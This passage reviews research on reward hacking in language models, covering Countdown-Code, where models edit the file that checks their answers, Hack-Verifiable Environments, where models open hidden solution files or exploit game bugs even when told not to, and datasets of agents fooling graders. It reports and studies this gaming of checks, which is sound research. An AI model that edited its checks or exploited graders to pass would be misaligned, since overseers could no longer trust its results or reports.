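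Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) released a simpler test in *Countdown-Code*. The model has to combine a set of numbers to reach a target, and it can edit both its answer file and the file that checks the answer. The model gets a reward if the check passes. The researchers separately calculate whether the arithmetic is correct, so any answer that passes with wrong arithmetic is an exploit.

Only two of the eight models learned to exploit the check through RL alone. The group then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, of which roughly 1.2 percent cheated. After further RL training, Qwen2.5-7B, which had not learned the exploit before, cheated in over 96 percent of its answers. Llama 3.1 8B still rarely cheated.

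Fine-tuning changes more than the number of cheating examples a model has seen, so this comparison alone doesn't prove those examples caused the difference. Khalifa and colleagues therefore ran another experiment with three small models, using 2,000 examples each time and varying only the share that cheated. Models trained with 10 or 20 percent cheating examples started cheating earlier than those trained with 5 percent. This is good evidence that the share of cheating examples matters, at least for small models on this task.

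### Counting exploits across many games

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, planted exploits in a collection of text games. While it plays, the model can browse a simulated file system that may contain the solution to a puzzle, a bug in the game's code or its opponent's instructions. The software records each time the model uses one of these, so nobody has to read the transcripts and decide what counts as cheating.

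They ran 12 models on 21 games, with five trajectories of three games each. On average, the models used an exploit in 17.2 percent of trajectories, with rates ranging from 8.5 percent for GPT-5.4 to 28.5 percent for Grok 4.1 Fast. With only five trajectories per game, the rate for any one game moves in steps of 20 percentage points, so the averages are more useful than the rates for individual games.

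Roth and colleagues also changed one condition at a time. Models generally cheated more as the puzzles got harder. Explicitly forbidding cheating reduced the rate but not to zero, and threatening to replace the model if it lost made little difference. In a series of ten Wordle games, a model that had cheated once nearly always cheated again. Roth and colleagues call this "addictive", but a simpler explanation is that the earlier games stayed in the model's context, so once it had found the solution file, the file's location was available in later games.

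The automatic count also depends on how an exploit is defined. Opening the hidden solution file counts as one even if the model was only looking around and never used the answer. The code is public, so anyone who disagrees can change the rule and run the games again.

Other groups have released recordings so that people can study exploits without producing them. *Terminal Wrench* (2026) contains 331 computer tasks with graders that an agent can fool and 3,632 recorded runs in which agents did so. The project began after its creators found that agents could bypass more than 15 percent of the graders in one set of tasks. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines 92,761 entries from eleven public datasets to test how well language models can spot reward hacking. It keeps the original labels, and the datasets don't all define reward hacking in the same way, so a single exploit rate for the whole collection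 would mean very little.
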